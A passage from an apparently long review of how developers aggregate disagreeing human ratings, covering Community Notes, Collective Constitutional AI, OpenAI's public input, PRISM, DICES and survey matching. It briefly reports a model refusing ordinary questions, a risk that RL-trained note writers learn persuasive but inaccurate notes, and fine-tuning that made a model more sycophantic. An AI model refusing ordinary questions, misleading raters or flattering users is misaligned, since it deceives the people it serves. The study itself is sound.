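X's single left-right factor doesn't capture some disagreements among raters. Andreou and Sirivianos refitted the basic model to 212.9 million ratings and gave each rater and note two factors instead of one. The first again ran from left to right. They interpret the second as trust in institutions such as health agencies and mainstream news outlets, and adding it improved predictions of ratings they had held out of the fit. Among notes with at least 100 ratings that barely divided raters politically, X published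 71.5% of those that also caused little disagreement on the second factor, but only 11.7% of those that caused the most.

A shortage of ratings can't easily explain that gap. When a note divides people over trust in institutions, X's one-line model treats it as one that people find somewhat unhelpful, and loses the information that one side supports it. Andreou and Sirivianos acknowledge that some of these notes may really be less helpful. To decide whether to publish the rest, X has to choose which disagreements a note must overcome, and adding a second factor to the model wouldn't settle that choice.

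In small language communities, a shortage of ratings seems to be the main problem. X published 7.76% of Greek notes, but the figure rises to 11.68% in a comparison that holds the number of ratings per note constant. Of the smallest language communities, only Hindi stays below the global publication rate in that comparison.

Agreement between opposing sides also doesn't guarantee accuracy, because both sides can make the same mistake. Stewart, Greenwold and Marselo (2025), in *Community Notes*, cite research by Allen and colleagues finding that notes rated helpful tend to be accurate in at least some domains. They also warn that the rule may leave out contentious claims that can be shown to be true or false. Andreou and Sirivianos mention a simulation by Truong and colleagues in which small coordinated groups could manipulate which notes appeared. The rule therefore gives better evidence that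 both sides accept a note than that the note is true, and weak evidence that an unpublished note was wrong.

### Training a model toward cross-group agreement

Because X publishes the ratings, a developer could use them to train a language model. Li, De and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Human Judgment in Community Notes with LLMs*, propose this under the name reinforcement learning from community feedback. Several of the authors work on Community Notes at X. The method would have four steps:

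1. A language model writes a note.
2. A reward model predicts how several different types of raters would rate it.
3. The program uses these predictions to estimate the note's intercept, i_n.
4. Reinforcement learning adjusts the language model to write notes with higher estimated intercepts.

Like Bakker and colleagues' consensus system, this method would predict the raters' differences first and combine them afterwards.

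Li and colleagues identify two risks in the training. The model might settle on a bland style that offends nobody, so they suggest also rewarding notes with an unusual style or approach. The model might also learn to write persuasive but inaccurate notes, since raters don't always check what they read. Rewarding novelty wouldn't help with that, and might even help the model find more tricks. People would still rate every finished note, but the model would have learned to write notes that they find agreeable.

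The proposal does not report a trained model. The closest later evidence comes from AI systems that write notes without this kind of training. *AI Fact-Checking in the Wild* (Li and Bakker, 2026) tested a language model with web search and a series of prompts, which wrote 1,614 notes on X between November 2025 and January 2026. The study compared these notes with 1,332 human notes on the same posts, using 108,169 ratings.

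On the scale from 0 to 1, politically neutral and left-leaning raters both rated the AI's notes about 0.10 higher than human notes, while right-leaning raters rated them only 0.01 higher. Li and Bakker describe the AI's notes as doing better across the political spectrum. The averages were higher in all three groups, but nearly all of the gain came from the left and centre, and a bridging rule is meant to require gains on both sides.

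X showed a smaller share of the AI's notes (13.07%) than of the human notes (18.02%), partly because the AI's notes arrived later. When both kinds of note appeared on a post, the human note came first 66% of the time, and the median AI note had 22 ratings, compared with 51 for the median human note. Among people who had rated every note on a post, the AI's notes had slightly higher intercepts (0.21 compared with 0.18), but there was no significant difference in how many notes qualified.

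The R Street Institute found the opposite ranking, with X showing 18.0% of AI notes and 8.9% of human notes. Its comparison includes notes on different posts, and AI accounts can write only about posts that enough users have flagged. The human notes in Li and Bakker's study were shown about twice as often as human notes in general, which suggests that flagged posts are easier to correct in a way both sides accept. Much of the gap R Street found may therefore come from which posts the AI accounts wrote about.

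*AI Can Learn Scientific Taste* (2026) also calls its method reinforcement learning from community feedback, but the feedback is how often scientists cite papers. Citations record what a research community does overall, and the method doesn't require opposing groups to agree.

### Training for the worst-off group

A related method trains a model for whichever group it serves worst. Chakraborty and colleagues (2024), in *MaxMin-RLHF*, replace the single reward in RLHF with

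the lowest of R_A, R_B, …,

where R_g is the average reward that the model's replies earn from group g. Training raises this minimum. This is the minimum welfare function applied to groups, so it would again favour Y over X.

In one of Chakraborty and colleagues' experiments, the majority preferred positive replies and the minority preferred short ones. The trained language model wrote replies that were both. These preferences are easy to reconcile, because a short reply can also be positive. A harder test would be an experiment in which one group wanted long replies and the other wanted short ones.

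The method needs an estimate of each group's reward, so it depends even more than Polis does on identifying the right groups. If the program doesn't separate group B from group A, it can't protect group B. If it creates a group out of a few careless raters, they can control the result. Suppose response W scores 6 in group A, 5 in group B and 1 in group C, while Y scores 5, 4 and 2. The rule selects Y because of group C, even if C contains only 2% of the raters and everyone else prefers W.

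As with Bakker and colleagues' minimum rule, pairwise comparisons can't show whether a score means the same thing in one group as in another. Group B's scores would fit the data equally well with ten points added to each, but group B would then look much better off than group A.

### From public votes to a constitution

The rules above are for choosing among particular items, but Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project, a research organisation, used the Polis score to choose general principles for a model to follow. Huang and colleagues describe the project, which builds on Constitutional AI, Anthropic's method of training a model with a written list of principles. In this method, the model writes pairs of replies, an AI model chooses the reply in each pair that better fits a principle, and these choices replace human comparisons about harmlessness.

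The project recruited 1,002 adults in the United States and asked them to vote on rules for a chatbot. Participants had to vote on 30 statements before they could add their own. They submitted 1,127 statements and cast 38,252 votes, or about 38 votes per person. The researchers had to make choices at every stage that could affect the final principles.

| Stage | What the researchers decided |
|---|---|
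| Recruitment | Match the country's adults by age, gender, income and region, and exclude people unfamiliar with generative AI |
| First statements | Begin with 21 examples, seven of which came directly from Anthropic's existing principles |
| Moderation | Remove duplicate, meaningless, offensive, irrelevant or unclear statements, and reword some others |
| Grouping | Use Polis's standard clustering, which found two opinion groups |
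| Selection | Take the highest-scoring statements until they contained 95 separate ideas, the number in Anthropic's own list |
| Merging | Combine similar statements by hand and give repeated ideas no extra weight |
| Rewording | Turn each statement into an instruction that begins "Choose the response that" |
| Training | Include the principles without ranking them, and reuse Anthropic's existing prompts |

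The researchers excluded people who didn't know about generative AI because an earlier trial without this filter had produced poor data. They expected the filter to cause little bias, noting that 58% of Americans had heard of ChatGPT by March 2023. But those who hadn't may have had different worries about chatbots. The sample also didn't match the population by race, because the survey company couldn't track it.

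Moderation reduced the 1,127 submissions to 275 statements. Much of this was probably tidying, but some decisions involved judgement about what a chatbot is. The researchers removed "The AI should report illegal activity" as irrelevant because the model could not report anything. A model that can send emails could report illegal activity, and many people would have strong opinions about whether it should.

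The selection rule gave each group a fairly strong veto. The lowest qualifying score was 0.723, and since neither group's support could exceed 100%, every selected statement had the support of at least 72.3% of each group. If the two groups supported a statement equally, that support had to be at least about 85%. *Alignment as Jurisprudence* (2026) objects that the process is a kind of majority rule. This is true within each opinion group, where more than a quarter of the members could reject a principle and still have it imposed on them, but the larger group couldn't impose a principle on the smaller one.

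Chance probably affected which statements qualified. If people spread their votes evenly, each of the 275 statements got about 139 votes, roughly 90 from the larger group and 49 from the smaller. The score of a statement with true support of 85% in both groups would then have a margin of error of about 0.1. The median score was 0.70, close to the cutoff, so a second sample could easily have produced a somewhat different list. The group sizes in the paper, 708 and 386, add up to 92 more people than took part, and the paper doesn't explain why.

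Participants did not vote on the final principles. The researchers merged one statement about "thoughtful and truthful answers" with another about helping people honestly, and participants who had agreed with either one never saw the combined version. Rewording could also make a principle more demanding. For example, "AI should be respectful" became an instruction to choose the most respectful response. A person might agree with the original statement and still prefer a blunt answer to an extremely polite one. A short second vote on the finished list would have shown whether people accepted these changes.

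### What changed in the model

To test the public's principles, the researchers trained two models in the same way, one on the public list and one on Anthropic's. The two lists shared about half their concepts. The public list put more emphasis on objectivity, impartiality and accessibility for people with disabilities, and it described good behaviour more often than bad behaviour to avoid.

The two models scored about the same on tests of general knowledge (72.3% for the public model and 72.4% for the other) and mathematics (85.6% and 85.2%). On BBQ, a test of whether a model relies on stereotypes when a question leaves out information, the public model showed less bias in all nine categories. The researchers suggest that the principle about accessibility may explain the relatively large improvement in the disability category.

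Human raters also talked to pairs of models and chose the replies they preferred. They found no clear difference in helpfulness. On harm, Anthropic's version scored 22 Elo points higher, which corresponds to winning about 53% of comparisons. This is a harmlessness score in the paper's text but a harmfulness score in its table, so it is unclear which model did better. The difference is small either way, and the raters were paid workers, not the people who had voted on the principles.

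The replies differed more on some individual questions. When the researchers asked whether the moon landing was faked, the public model explained the scientific evidence that it was real, while the other model refused to answer. But the public model refused political opinion questions more often, so its answers matched the opinions of every political group less well, by two to three percentage points. People had agreed that a chatbot should be impartial, and a model that follows this rule will be worse at expressing their political opinions.

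None of these tests directly measured whether the model followed its principles. Huang and colleagues acknowledge this, and *C3AI* (2025) noted that nobody had investigated how closely such models follow a specific principle. The experiment is good evidence that a developer can turn public votes into training data without making a model less capable, but it doesn't show that the public would recognise the resulting model as what it had asked for.

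The principles also give no guidance on what to do when they conflict. For example, one of the researchers' opening statements was about prioritising marginalised communities, and another was about protecting free speech even when the content might be harmful. A person can accept both and still need to choose between them when a user asks for an offensive joke. Huang and colleagues left such choices to the model.

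Moral graph elicitation, which Klingefjord and colleagues proposed in 2024, tries to connect values to particular situations. A language model interviews people about what matters to them in a case, such as a user asking for advice about abortion. Other participants then judge whether one value is wiser than another in that case, and these judgements form the links in a graph of values. The graph can show which value should guide a reply in a given context. But the language model helps word the values, so it has some of the same influence that the researchers had when they merged and reworded statements.

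### OpenAI's public input on the Model Spec

OpenAI began with its own document, the Model Spec, instead of asking the public to write one. The Model Spec describes how the company wants its models to behave. In February 2025, OpenAI said it was running pilot studies in which about 1,000 people reviewed model behaviour and proposed rules. OpenAI's *Collective alignment* (2025), published that August, reports a survey of more than 1,000 people worldwide. OpenAI compared their views with the Model Spec, found that the two largely agreed, and changed the document in response to some of the disagreements.

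LLMBase's *OpenAI Collective Alignment Model Spec Update* (2025), a news report, describes 80% agreement, participants from more than 50 countries, and a change to the guidelines on generating political content. According to a summary on Longterm Wiki, OpenAI turned the disagreements into proposals, adopted some, deferred others, and set the rest aside for reasons of principle or feasibility. The summary also says that OpenAI released the survey data for other researchers to use.

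An overall agreement rate of 80% doesn't show how disagreement is distributed among people, a weakness that cross-group rules try to correct. Everyone might disagree with a fifth of the document's judgements, or four-fifths of people might agree with all of them and the rest with none. A sample of a thousand people from more than 50 countries is also too small to give precise results for most of those countries, since an even spread would include at most about 20 people from each.

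OpenAI's process fits Coyne's second role for raters, in which they supply evidence and somebody else decides. This is a reasonable use of a survey and can show the company where its judgement differs from the participants'. The process doesn't give participants authority over the model, because OpenAI could set their preferences aside. In *Our approach to the Model Spec*, a later, undated document, OpenAI says it is still investing in public feedback of this kind.

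### Whether the rules favour safe subjects

A rule that selects for agreement will find items that are easy to agree on, which may not be the most important. In Collective Constitutional AI, the median statement had a polarisation index of 0.25, where 0 means everyone voted the same way and 1 means an even split. An index of 0.25 would result if, for example, 85% agreed, 10% disagreed and 5% passed. Huang and colleagues present this as a sign of common ground that could cross partisan divides. But people voted on short, general statements such as "AI should be respectful", and the researchers did not ask how important each one was. They acknowledge that people may agree on a principle but disagree about how to apply it. As with consensus statements, asking both groups to judge specific replies would be a better test.

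One reply to this criticism is that easy agreement can still be useful. About half of the public's concepts did not overlap with Anthropic's list, so the process found things that people wanted and the company hadn't included. One of these was accessibility, which may have qualified because either opinion group seems unlikely to object to it.

Supporters of cross-group rules can also argue that agreement on a subject may be possible even if most current attempts fail. X displayed 15.8% of political notes written by AI accounts, compared with 5.7% of those written by people. If neutral wording and good sources explain the difference, better writing could make agreement possible on more contested subjects. They may explain part of it, but the AI accounts also had an easier set of posts to work with, so the figures don't measure how much the writing helped.

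The agenda is harder to defend, because somebody decides what the groups get to vote on. On Community Notes, volunteers have most of this power. The bridging rule can reject a biased note, but it can't supply a missing one. Andreou and Sirivianos found that people tend to write notes that match their own viewpoint (a correlation of 0.54 on the left–right factor) and that a small minority of raters casts most of the ratings. AI accounts may concentrate this power further. The R Street Institute found that the 24 active AI accounts produced 7.4% of all notes but 13.9% of the notes X showed, and their operators are mostly unknown.

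In the AI projects, the developers had more control. Huang and colleagues argue that their opening statements are unlikely to have made much difference, since participants' own statements soon outnumbered them. This is plausible for any single statement, but participants also learned from these examples what a suitable rule looks like. In earlier trials without examples, participants often proposed rules that the researchers considered out of scope. The researchers could test this by randomly giving half the participants a different set of opening statements and comparing the two final lists.

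Requiring agreement can also leave a disputed subject without a note or principle. A post with no qualifying note stays up uncorrected. If no principle about political persuasion qualifies, the model will still answer requests for it, and its behaviour will depend on its other training and the company's own policies. A developer can at least publish the items that split the groups and what it decided to do about them. Huang and colleagues released their voting data, so other researchers can find the statements that one group supported and the other rejected, and ask both groups what they would accept instead.

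## Testing whether the result matches the wider population

After merging the labels or writing a joint statement, a developer can claim that its raters accept the result, that new people from the same pool would accept it, or that the target population would. The earlier example with responses X, Y and Z shows that a result can hold for the pool but not for the target population. If four-fifths of the raters belong to group A, X has the highest average rating and will probably win again with new raters from the same pool. But Y has the highest average in an evenly split population, and the developer will only discover this by asking people from outside the pool.

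### What each claim needs

To check the first claim, the developer can show the result to the people who supplied the ratings. They will probably like it, because the developer chose it for its high ratings from them. Suppose 16 candidate statements are equally good, each with a population average of 5 on a seven-point scale, and individual ratings have a standard deviation of 1.5. If five people rate each statement, each average has a standard error of 1.5 / √5 = 0.67. The highest of the 16 averages will typically be about 1.8 standard errors too high, so the winner will appear to score about 6.2, although five new raters would give it about 5 on average.

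Testing the second claim therefore requires people whose ratings played no part in the choice. The participants whose opinions Bakker and colleagues left out nearly met this condition, and they agreed with the statements less than the other participants did. Testing the third claim requires a new sample from the target population.

PRISM provides the most demanding test of the first claim. In late 2023, 1,500 people from 75 countries talked to 21 language models and rated the replies for *The PRISM Alignment Dataset* (Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues, 2024). Two years later, 530 of them returned for *PRISM-X* (Kirk, Liu and colleagues, 2026). The researchers had fine-tuned a small open model, Llama 3.1 8B, on everyone's pooled preferences. Each returning participant talked to this model, the ordinary version and two personalised models without knowing which was which. Participants preferred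 the pooled model to the ordinary one, and fine-tuning on each person's own ratings improved on the pooled model only slightly.

So the pooled feedback still produced a model these raters liked in new conversations two years later. But everyone who judged the model came from the group whose feedback had trained it, and about two-thirds of that group didn't return. Adding a few hundred newcomers would have tested the second claim as well. Fine-tuning also made the model more sycophantic, more inclined to seek a relationship with the user, and wordier. Kirk and colleagues warn that people reward such traits in a short test but that the long-term effects may be harmful.

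The table shows who judged the finished result in the main studies that used real people's feedback.

| Method | Who judged the result | Claim this supports |
|---|---|---|
| Joint statements (Bakker and colleagues) | Group members, and people on the same platform whose opinions the system left out | Raters accept it, with some evidence about new people from the pool |
| Habermas Machine (Tessler and colleagues) | The group that produced each statement, including groups from a sample matched to the UK population | Raters accept it |
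| Fine-tuning on pooled PRISM ratings (Kirk and colleagues) | 530 of the original raters | Raters accept it |
| Public constitution (Huang and colleagues) | Paid raters who had not voted on the principles | None of the three |
| Majority votes, averages and consensus filters (Ali and colleagues) | GPT-4o-mini | None of the three |

None of these studies showed the finished result to a fresh sample of the target population and asked whether people accepted it. Huang and colleagues matched their voters to US adults on several characteristics, but those voters didn't judge the finished model. Several other methods, including the proportional veto core and Crowd-PrefRL, have been tested only on simulated people.

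### Designing the test

A test of the third claim could go as follows:

1. Name the population, such as adults living in Brazil or people who used the product last month.
2. Draw a new sample from it, leaving out anyone who supplied ratings.
3. Show people the consensus output alongside plausible alternatives, in random order and without labels.
4. Report the result for the whole sample and for each important subgroup, with the number of people and the margin of error.

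The best sample is a probability sample, in which everyone in the population has a known chance of selection. A company can draw a probability sample of its users from its list of accounts. Sampling a whole country this way is expensive, so researchers often use a quota sample instead, recruiting volunteers until the numbers match the census on characteristics such as age and region. A quota sample can still differ from the population on characteristics without quotas. PRISM's UK and US samples, of about 300 people each, matched the census on age, gender and ethnicity, though with some skew that the researchers only partly corrected. Everyone in both samples also spoke English and did paid tasks online.

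An approval rate means little without alternatives to compare it with. The Malaysian participants in *Hidden Consensus* accepted 65% of everything they saw, so a consensus reply that 70% of them accepted would be barely better than an ordinary one. Sensible alternatives include the model's reply before training, the winner of a simple majority vote, and the reply that each opposing group likes best. If the wider population prefers one of these to the consensus reply, the extra work of finding the consensus reply has achieved little.

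A developer also needs enough people. Suppose 55% of the population prefers the consensus reply to an alternative. To have an 80% chance of distinguishing this from an even split, at the usual 5% significance level, the test needs about

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × 0.25 / 0.05² = 784 people,

each making one comparison. Doing the same for a group that makes up 5% of the population would take an ordinary sample of nearly 16,000. It is cheaper to recruit extra members of that group and give them less weight in the overall result.

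Simulating participants with language models would be cheaper still, but the simulations are poor substitutes for people. In *PRISM-X*, GPT-4o role-played each of the 530 participants. The simulated participants ranked the four models in roughly the same order as the real participants did. But they predicted individual judgements much less well than people's own earlier answers did, talked about different subjects, and were more influenced by where a model appeared on the screen. A simulation may help a developer find faults in the questionnaire, but it can't show that a population accepts a result.

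### What reweighting can correct

If the sample doesn't match the population, the developer can reweight it. Post-stratification sorts people into groups whose population shares are known and gives each person the weight

w = group's share of the population / group's share of the sample.

If four A raters and one B rater stand for an evenly split population, each A rater gets a weight of 0.5 / 0.8 = 0.625 and the B rater gets 0.5 / 0.2 = 2.5. The estimate is now less certain, because it depends more on one person. The effective sample size measures this loss:

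n_eff = (sum of weights)² / (sum of squared weights) = 5² / (4 × 0.625² + 2.5²) = 3.2.

The five ratings provide about as much information as 3.2 equally weighted ones. Even this figure overstates how much they provide, because one person represents half the population and the data can't show whether other members of group B would agree. With 80 A raters and 20 B raters, the effective sample size is 64, and the developer can at least see how much the 20 B raters differ from one another.

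Reweighting also assumes that the raters from each group resemble the rest of that group. Suppose groups A and B are the same size, and 80% of group A would accept a reply. In group B, 10% of people do paid work online, and 70% of them would accept the reply, compared with 30% of everyone else. The true acceptance rate is therefore 34% in group B and 57% in the whole population. If the developer recruits only online workers, it will find 70% acceptance in group B, and even perfect weights will give 75% overall. Recruiting thousands more online workers would make this estimate more precise but would not bring it closer to 57%.

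Dividing people into smaller groups can help, but only if each group has enough raters. Two genders, five age bands, four levels of education and ten regions make 400 combinations, so a sample of 1,000 has an average of 2.5 people in each. Combinations can still matter. *Intersectionality in Conversational AI Safety* (2023) found that race and ethnicity affected safety ratings only in combination with other factors. South Asian women were more likely than White raters to call a conversation unsafe, and East Asian women were less likely. Separate weights for "Asian" and "female" would not account for these differences. Wu and Bodhwani suggest statistical models that use data from larger groups to help estimate results for smaller ones, provided the researchers state what the models assume.

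A developer can partly check the weights by asking its raters a few questions from a high-quality national survey. If their weighted answers differ from the survey's, the weights haven't made the raters typical of the population. Matching answers don't prove that the raters are typical, because they could still have unusual tastes in chatbots.

### How many raters each item needs

Developers usually collect three to five ratings per item, which is far too few to estimate what share of people accept a particular reply. If opinion is evenly split, the standard error is 22 percentage points with five raters, 10 with 25 and 5 with 100.

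The answer changes if the developer wants an average over all of a model's replies. With N items, K ratings on each and R different raters, the uncertainty is roughly

variance of the average = V_items / N + V_raters / R + V_noise / (N × K),

where the three V terms measure how much items differ, how much raters differ in general strictness, and how much ratings vary for other reasons. If the developer can afford 1,000 ratings, the last term is fixed, and rating 1,000 replies once gives a more certain average than rating 100 replies ten times. In line with this, *Finding Replicable Human Evaluations via Stable Ranking Probability* (2024) found that rating every item once ranked systems more consistently than rating half as many items twice. The formula also shows why it matters how many people do the work. If five people supply all 1,000 ratings, V_raters / R stays large however many replies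 they judge.

More raters per item help when the developer wants to know whether a model reproduces the spread of opinion. *How Many Ratings per Item are Necessary for Reliable Significance Testing?* (2024) found in simulations that telling two models apart by their average distance from human ratings took at least 25 raters per item, even with 1,000 items. But when models were compared by how many items each won, extra items were more useful than extra raters.

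In *Improving Reproducibility in Evaluation through Multi-Level Annotator Modeling*, Pandita, Welty and colleagues (2026) repeated this kind of test by resampling real ratings. They built one model that answered as the raters did and a worse one with 30% of its answers randomly altered, then looked for the smallest number of ratings needed to tell them apart. On DICES, a set of safety ratings, comparing the most common labels took 5,000 ratings, with 40 raters per conversation. Comparing the full spread of ratings took 1,000, with 100 raters per conversation, but that covers only ten conversations, which is too few to represent what people ask a chatbot. On a set of toxicity ratings, one rater per comment worked best for comparing the most common labels.

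The study also shows that researchers can underestimate how many ratings they need if they ignore that the same people rate many items. A strict rater lowers the score of everything they judge, so 20 of their ratings contain less information than one rating from each of 20 people. When Pandita and colleagues kept each batch of toxicity ratings together with its raters, comparing the most common labels took 2,500 ratings. Treating the ratings on each comment as unrelated had suggested that 500 would be enough.

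Experts don't remove the need for more raters. In *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback* (2026), three experts rated language models' responses for a study of safety in mental health. The reliability of a single expert's ratings was 0.27, meaning that only about 27% of the variation reflected real differences between responses. If one rater's reliability is r, the reliability of an average of k raters is

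kr / (1 + (k − 1)r).

This gives about 0.52 for three experts, and it would take about 25 to reach 0.9. The experts disagreed mostly because they worked from different clinical frameworks. An average of 25 experts would be stable, but its value would therefore depend on how many followed each framework.

### Errors that cancel out

Even a large, well-weighted sample can hide a failure if the developer reports only the total. Wu and Bodhwani give a hypothetical example in which a model predicts how each of two equal-sized groups will answer a question with two options.

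| | People choosing the first option | Model's prediction |
|---|---|---|
| First group | 80% | 20% |
| Second group | 20% | 80% |
| Everyone | 50% | 50% |

The total variation distance between two sets of shares is half the sum of the absolute differences between them. For everyone combined, it is zero, a perfect match. Within each group, it is (|0.8 − 0.2| + |0.2 − 0.8|) / 2 = 0.6, so the model is wrong about both groups by 60 percentage points.

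Overall approval of a consensus reply can also stay the same while approval within groups changes. Suppose the old reply was acceptable to 80% of group A and 40% of group B, and the new one is acceptable to 40% of A and 80% of B. If the groups are the same size, both replies have 60% approval, so a test that compares only totals will show no difference, even though many people have lost a reply they found acceptable.

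The overall distance can also be small when a model omits a minority opinion entirely. In another of Wu and Bodhwani's examples, people divide 70%, 20% and 10% among three answers, while the model's shares are 70%, 30% and 0%. The total variation distance is only 0.1, but the model never gives the answer that 10% of people chose.

The developer still has to combine the subgroup results, and can weight groups by size, weight them equally or take the lowest score. The developer should choose a method before seeing the results, since the choice may determine whether the consensus reply wins.

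### How the choice of raters changes the winner

PRISM's participants chose their own subjects, and the researchers encouraged many of them to discuss their values or something controversial. When the researchers ranked the 21 models using only US participants, Google's palm-2 fell four places from its overall rank. Among participants in Asia, llama-7b fell seven places, and in Africa mistral-7b rose seven. Rankings also varied by subject, with zephyr-7b doing well in controversial conversations but poorly in those with no set theme.

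Some of these movements are probably due to chance. When the researchers drew 100 people at random, the top ten models had fairly similar scores, so a small change could move a model several places in the ranking.

A second experiment measured how the result changed when different people chose the model. The program drew 10, 20, 50 or 100 people from the representative US or UK sample and selected the model they rated highest on average. It also did this with groups of 100 made up only of men, only of White people or only of people aged 45 and over. It then calculated how well the selected model suited the whole sample and the people outside the chosen group.

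Smaller samples were more likely to select a worse model, and sampling from only one group tended to leave other people worse off. In the US, samples of 100 White people seemed to select better models for the population as a whole than representative samples did, but they selected worse ones for people who weren't White. A developer looking only at the overall average would have preferred the White-only samples.

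The most popular model in the US sample had only a 45% chance of being a participant's first choice. Kirk and colleagues conclude that no single model should be expected to satisfy everyone, which is probably true. But participants were choosing among up to four replies, so a typical model would be the first choice about 25% of the time. Someone who preferred another reply might also have been content with the most popular model's reply. The program drew its raters from the same few hundred people it used as the population, so the experiment can show the effect of a small or lopsided draw, but not the effect of recruiting everyone from one platform.

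DICES makes it easier to compare groups of raters because everyone judged the same conversations. In *DICES Dataset*, Aroyo, Taylor and colleagues (2023) had 123 people in the United States rate 350 conversations in which someone had tried to provoke a chatbot into an unsafe answer. The researchers counted a rating as "unsafe" if the rater answered yes to any of 16 questions about harm, bias and similar problems. After they removed 19 raters for poor work, about 60% of the remaining ratings were "safe", 33% "unsafe" and 6% "unsure".

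In-house safety experts also labelled each conversation and disagreed with the crowd's majority on 34% of them. The experts called 30% of all conversations unsafe when the majority called them safe, and did the opposite on 4%. Part of this gap may come from majority voting, which labels a conversation "safe" even if 40% of raters object. The experts also write the guidelines that raters normally follow, so they may have been applying company policy, which the public doesn't necessarily agree with.

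Agreement within each racial group depended on how Aroyo and colleagues measured it. Latine raters had the highest inter-rater reliability, but White raters were the most likely to choose their group's most popular answer. The samples are also small. With 13 multiracial raters, the margin of error for one conversation is as much as 27 percentage points. The researchers aimed for similar numbers of Asian, Black, Latine and White raters, so anyone who wants a figure for the US population has to reweight the data first.

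The quality filter changed the demographic balance of the rater pool. 14 of the 61 men failed the check but only 5 of the 62 women did, a difference that would arise by chance about one time in 40. None of the 22 Latine raters failed, compared with 6 of the 29 Black raters. The men may have been more careless, but a developer using the filtered ratings should check whether the conclusions also hold with all 123 people.

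### Replies that nobody was offered

Even raters who perfectly represent the population can only choose among the replies they see. *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (Zhang, Milli and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a user who writes, "I'm struggling with a loss". Some people would want a reply that draws on their faith, and others would want a secular one. If the model generates only secular candidates, no voting rule or welfare function can select a religious reply, and the ratings won't show that anyone wanted one.

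To find out how common this problem is, the researchers surveyed 15,000 people in nationally representative samples from the United States, France, Italy, Brazil and India. Each person saw 20 everyday prompts and chose among four replies to each. The researchers had prepared three of the replies by hand. For some prompts, these were traditional, secular and balanced replies. Other prompts contrasted self-expression with "survival" values, which emphasise economic and physical security. The fourth reply was the default from Llama 3.3 70B.

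People varied widely within every country, but the 21 language models the researchers tested did not. In English, nearly all the models' replies leaned towards secular and self-expression values, a range that covered only 41% of the participants' own scores. The other 59% might still accept the models' replies. The main analysis left out every case in which a participant chose Llama's default reply, which removes some of the best evidence that people were satisfied with it. The scores are also averages over several prompts, so a person who chose traditional replies half the time and secular ones the other half gets the same score as someone who always chose the balanced reply.

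The evidence about the candidate replies is stronger. Developers usually get several replies by running a model repeatedly with some randomness. Only 15% of sets of four replies made this way contained a traditional reply, and 30% contained one expressing survival values. When the researchers instead asked for four replies "that represent diverse values" in a single prompt, these figures rose to 60% and 53%. They call this negatively correlated sampling, because including one kind of reply makes another of the same kind less likely.

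The wider range also affected what models could learn. Zhang and colleagues used prompts from PRISM and had GPT-4o choose the reply that best fitted a particular value. Fine-tuning on ordinary candidate replies barely moved the models towards that value, even when the replies came from PRISM's 21 models. With more varied candidates, the fine-tuned models beat the originals in about 70% to 90% of comparisons, which GPT-4o also judged. The experiment shows that narrow candidates prevent a model from learning a preference, but it didn't test whether people would like the result.

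The researchers then collected a new dataset, Community Alignment, with 233,319 comparisons from 3,603 people in the same five countries. At least ten people rated each of 2,582 prompts, whereas only one person rated each prompt in PRISM. A developer could use these prompts to test the second claim with little effort, by choosing a winner from half the raters' votes and checking whether the other half prefer it too. To test the third claim, the developer could use the design of the 15,000-person survey and replace one of the prepared replies with a consensus method's output.

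### Matching survey answers

Another way to compare a model with a population is to ask it the questions that pollsters ask people. *Whose Opinions Do Language Models Reflect?* (Santurkar, Durmus and colleagues, 2023) did this with OpinionQA, a set of 1,498 multiple-choice questions from Pew Research surveys of Americans. The researchers measured the probability that each of nine models assigned to each answer, and compared them with the weighted answers of the US public and of 60 demographic groups.

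The score for a question with N ordered answers is

score = 1 − W / (N − 1),

where W, the Wasserstein distance, is the average number of steps along the scale that the model's answers would have to move to match people's. If everyone answers "a great deal" on a four-point scale and the model always answers "a fair amount", W is 1 and the score is 0.67. If the model always answers "not at all", the score is 0.

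The models matched the public about as well as Democrats and Republicans matched each other on climate change, and training on human feedback tended to make the match worse. text-davinci-003, which had this training, scored between 0.66 and 0.72 with five groups ranging from very conservative to very liberal. The much simpler ada, which did not, scored between 0.79 and 0.82. But a model can score well on this measure by spreading its answers evenly. If people divide 40%, 30%, 20% and 10% among four answers, a model that gives each answer 25% scores 0.83. text-davinci-003 scored low partly because it strongly favoured one answer. For example, it gave Joe Biden an approval rating above 99%.

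These models are long out of date, but researchers still use the questions. In *Distributional Alignment of LLMs and Its Generalization Properties* (October 2026), Jo fine-tuned a very small model, Llama 3.2 1B, directly on the survey percentages. Its average Wasserstein distance from people's answers fell from 0.22 to 0.13 on questions it hadn't seen. Making the original model less confident by the same amount on every question reduced the distance to 0.17, so part of the gain didn't require learning what people think.

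The unseen questions may also have resembled the training questions, since Santurkar and colleagues note that different Pew surveys often cover the same issues, such as guns. Jo found that what the model learned about one topic carried over to another only if opinions on the two were related. Holding out whole groups of people, or surveys from a later year, would be a harder test.

Open-ended questions were much harder. Jo used questions from the game show *Family Feud*, such as what people read besides books, and compared the model's answers with those of 100 respondents. Fine-tuning reduced the average total variation distance from about 0.74 to 0.67, where 1 means no overlap. On about a fifth of the new questions, the model still gave no answer that any respondent had given. Training on this dataset also made the model worse at creative writing.

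Matching response frequencies has become a common aim of research on disagreement, accounting for 18 of the 38 entries in Wu and Bodhwani's classification of the field. They warn that a good match on a model's answer probabilities, the answers it writes or the percentages it predicts when asked doesn't guarantee a match on the other two. A model can also come close to each country's answers while exaggerating or shrinking the differences between countries.

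### Why a match is not an endorsement

One survey question in Jo's study was how high a priority the US government should give to spending more on education. About 54% of people called it a top priority, 34% an important but lesser one, and 8% a low priority, while 4% said it should not be done. A chatbot that matched these figures would tell about half its users that more spending was a top priority and one in 25 that the government shouldn't do it. Its answers would match the survey perfectly, but each user would see only one, and many would disagree with the one they saw.

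People may also want a chatbot to do something other than repeat their opinions. Before talking to any models, PRISM's participants rated the importance of various qualities from 0 to 100. Factual accuracy, fluency and helpfulness averaged between 86 and 89, with fairly little disagreement. Reflecting the participant's own values averaged 54, with a standard deviation of 26. The voters in Collective Constitutional AI also asked for impartiality.

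Santurkar and colleagues present OpinionQA as a way to examine models and advise against treating it as a target, partly because an exact match with public opinion may not be desirable. A poll shows what people believe, but a developer needs a further reason to make a model express those beliefs. Forecasting a referendum clearly provides one, because the model should match the voters, including those whose views the developer dislikes.

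For a chatbot, the more relevant test is to show people its replies. A new sample of people could compare three replies: one from a model trained on survey answers, one that sets out the main positions, and one produced by a consensus method. Jo's study and the one by Santurkar and colleagues compared models only with answers people had already given, so neither shows which of these replies the public would accept.
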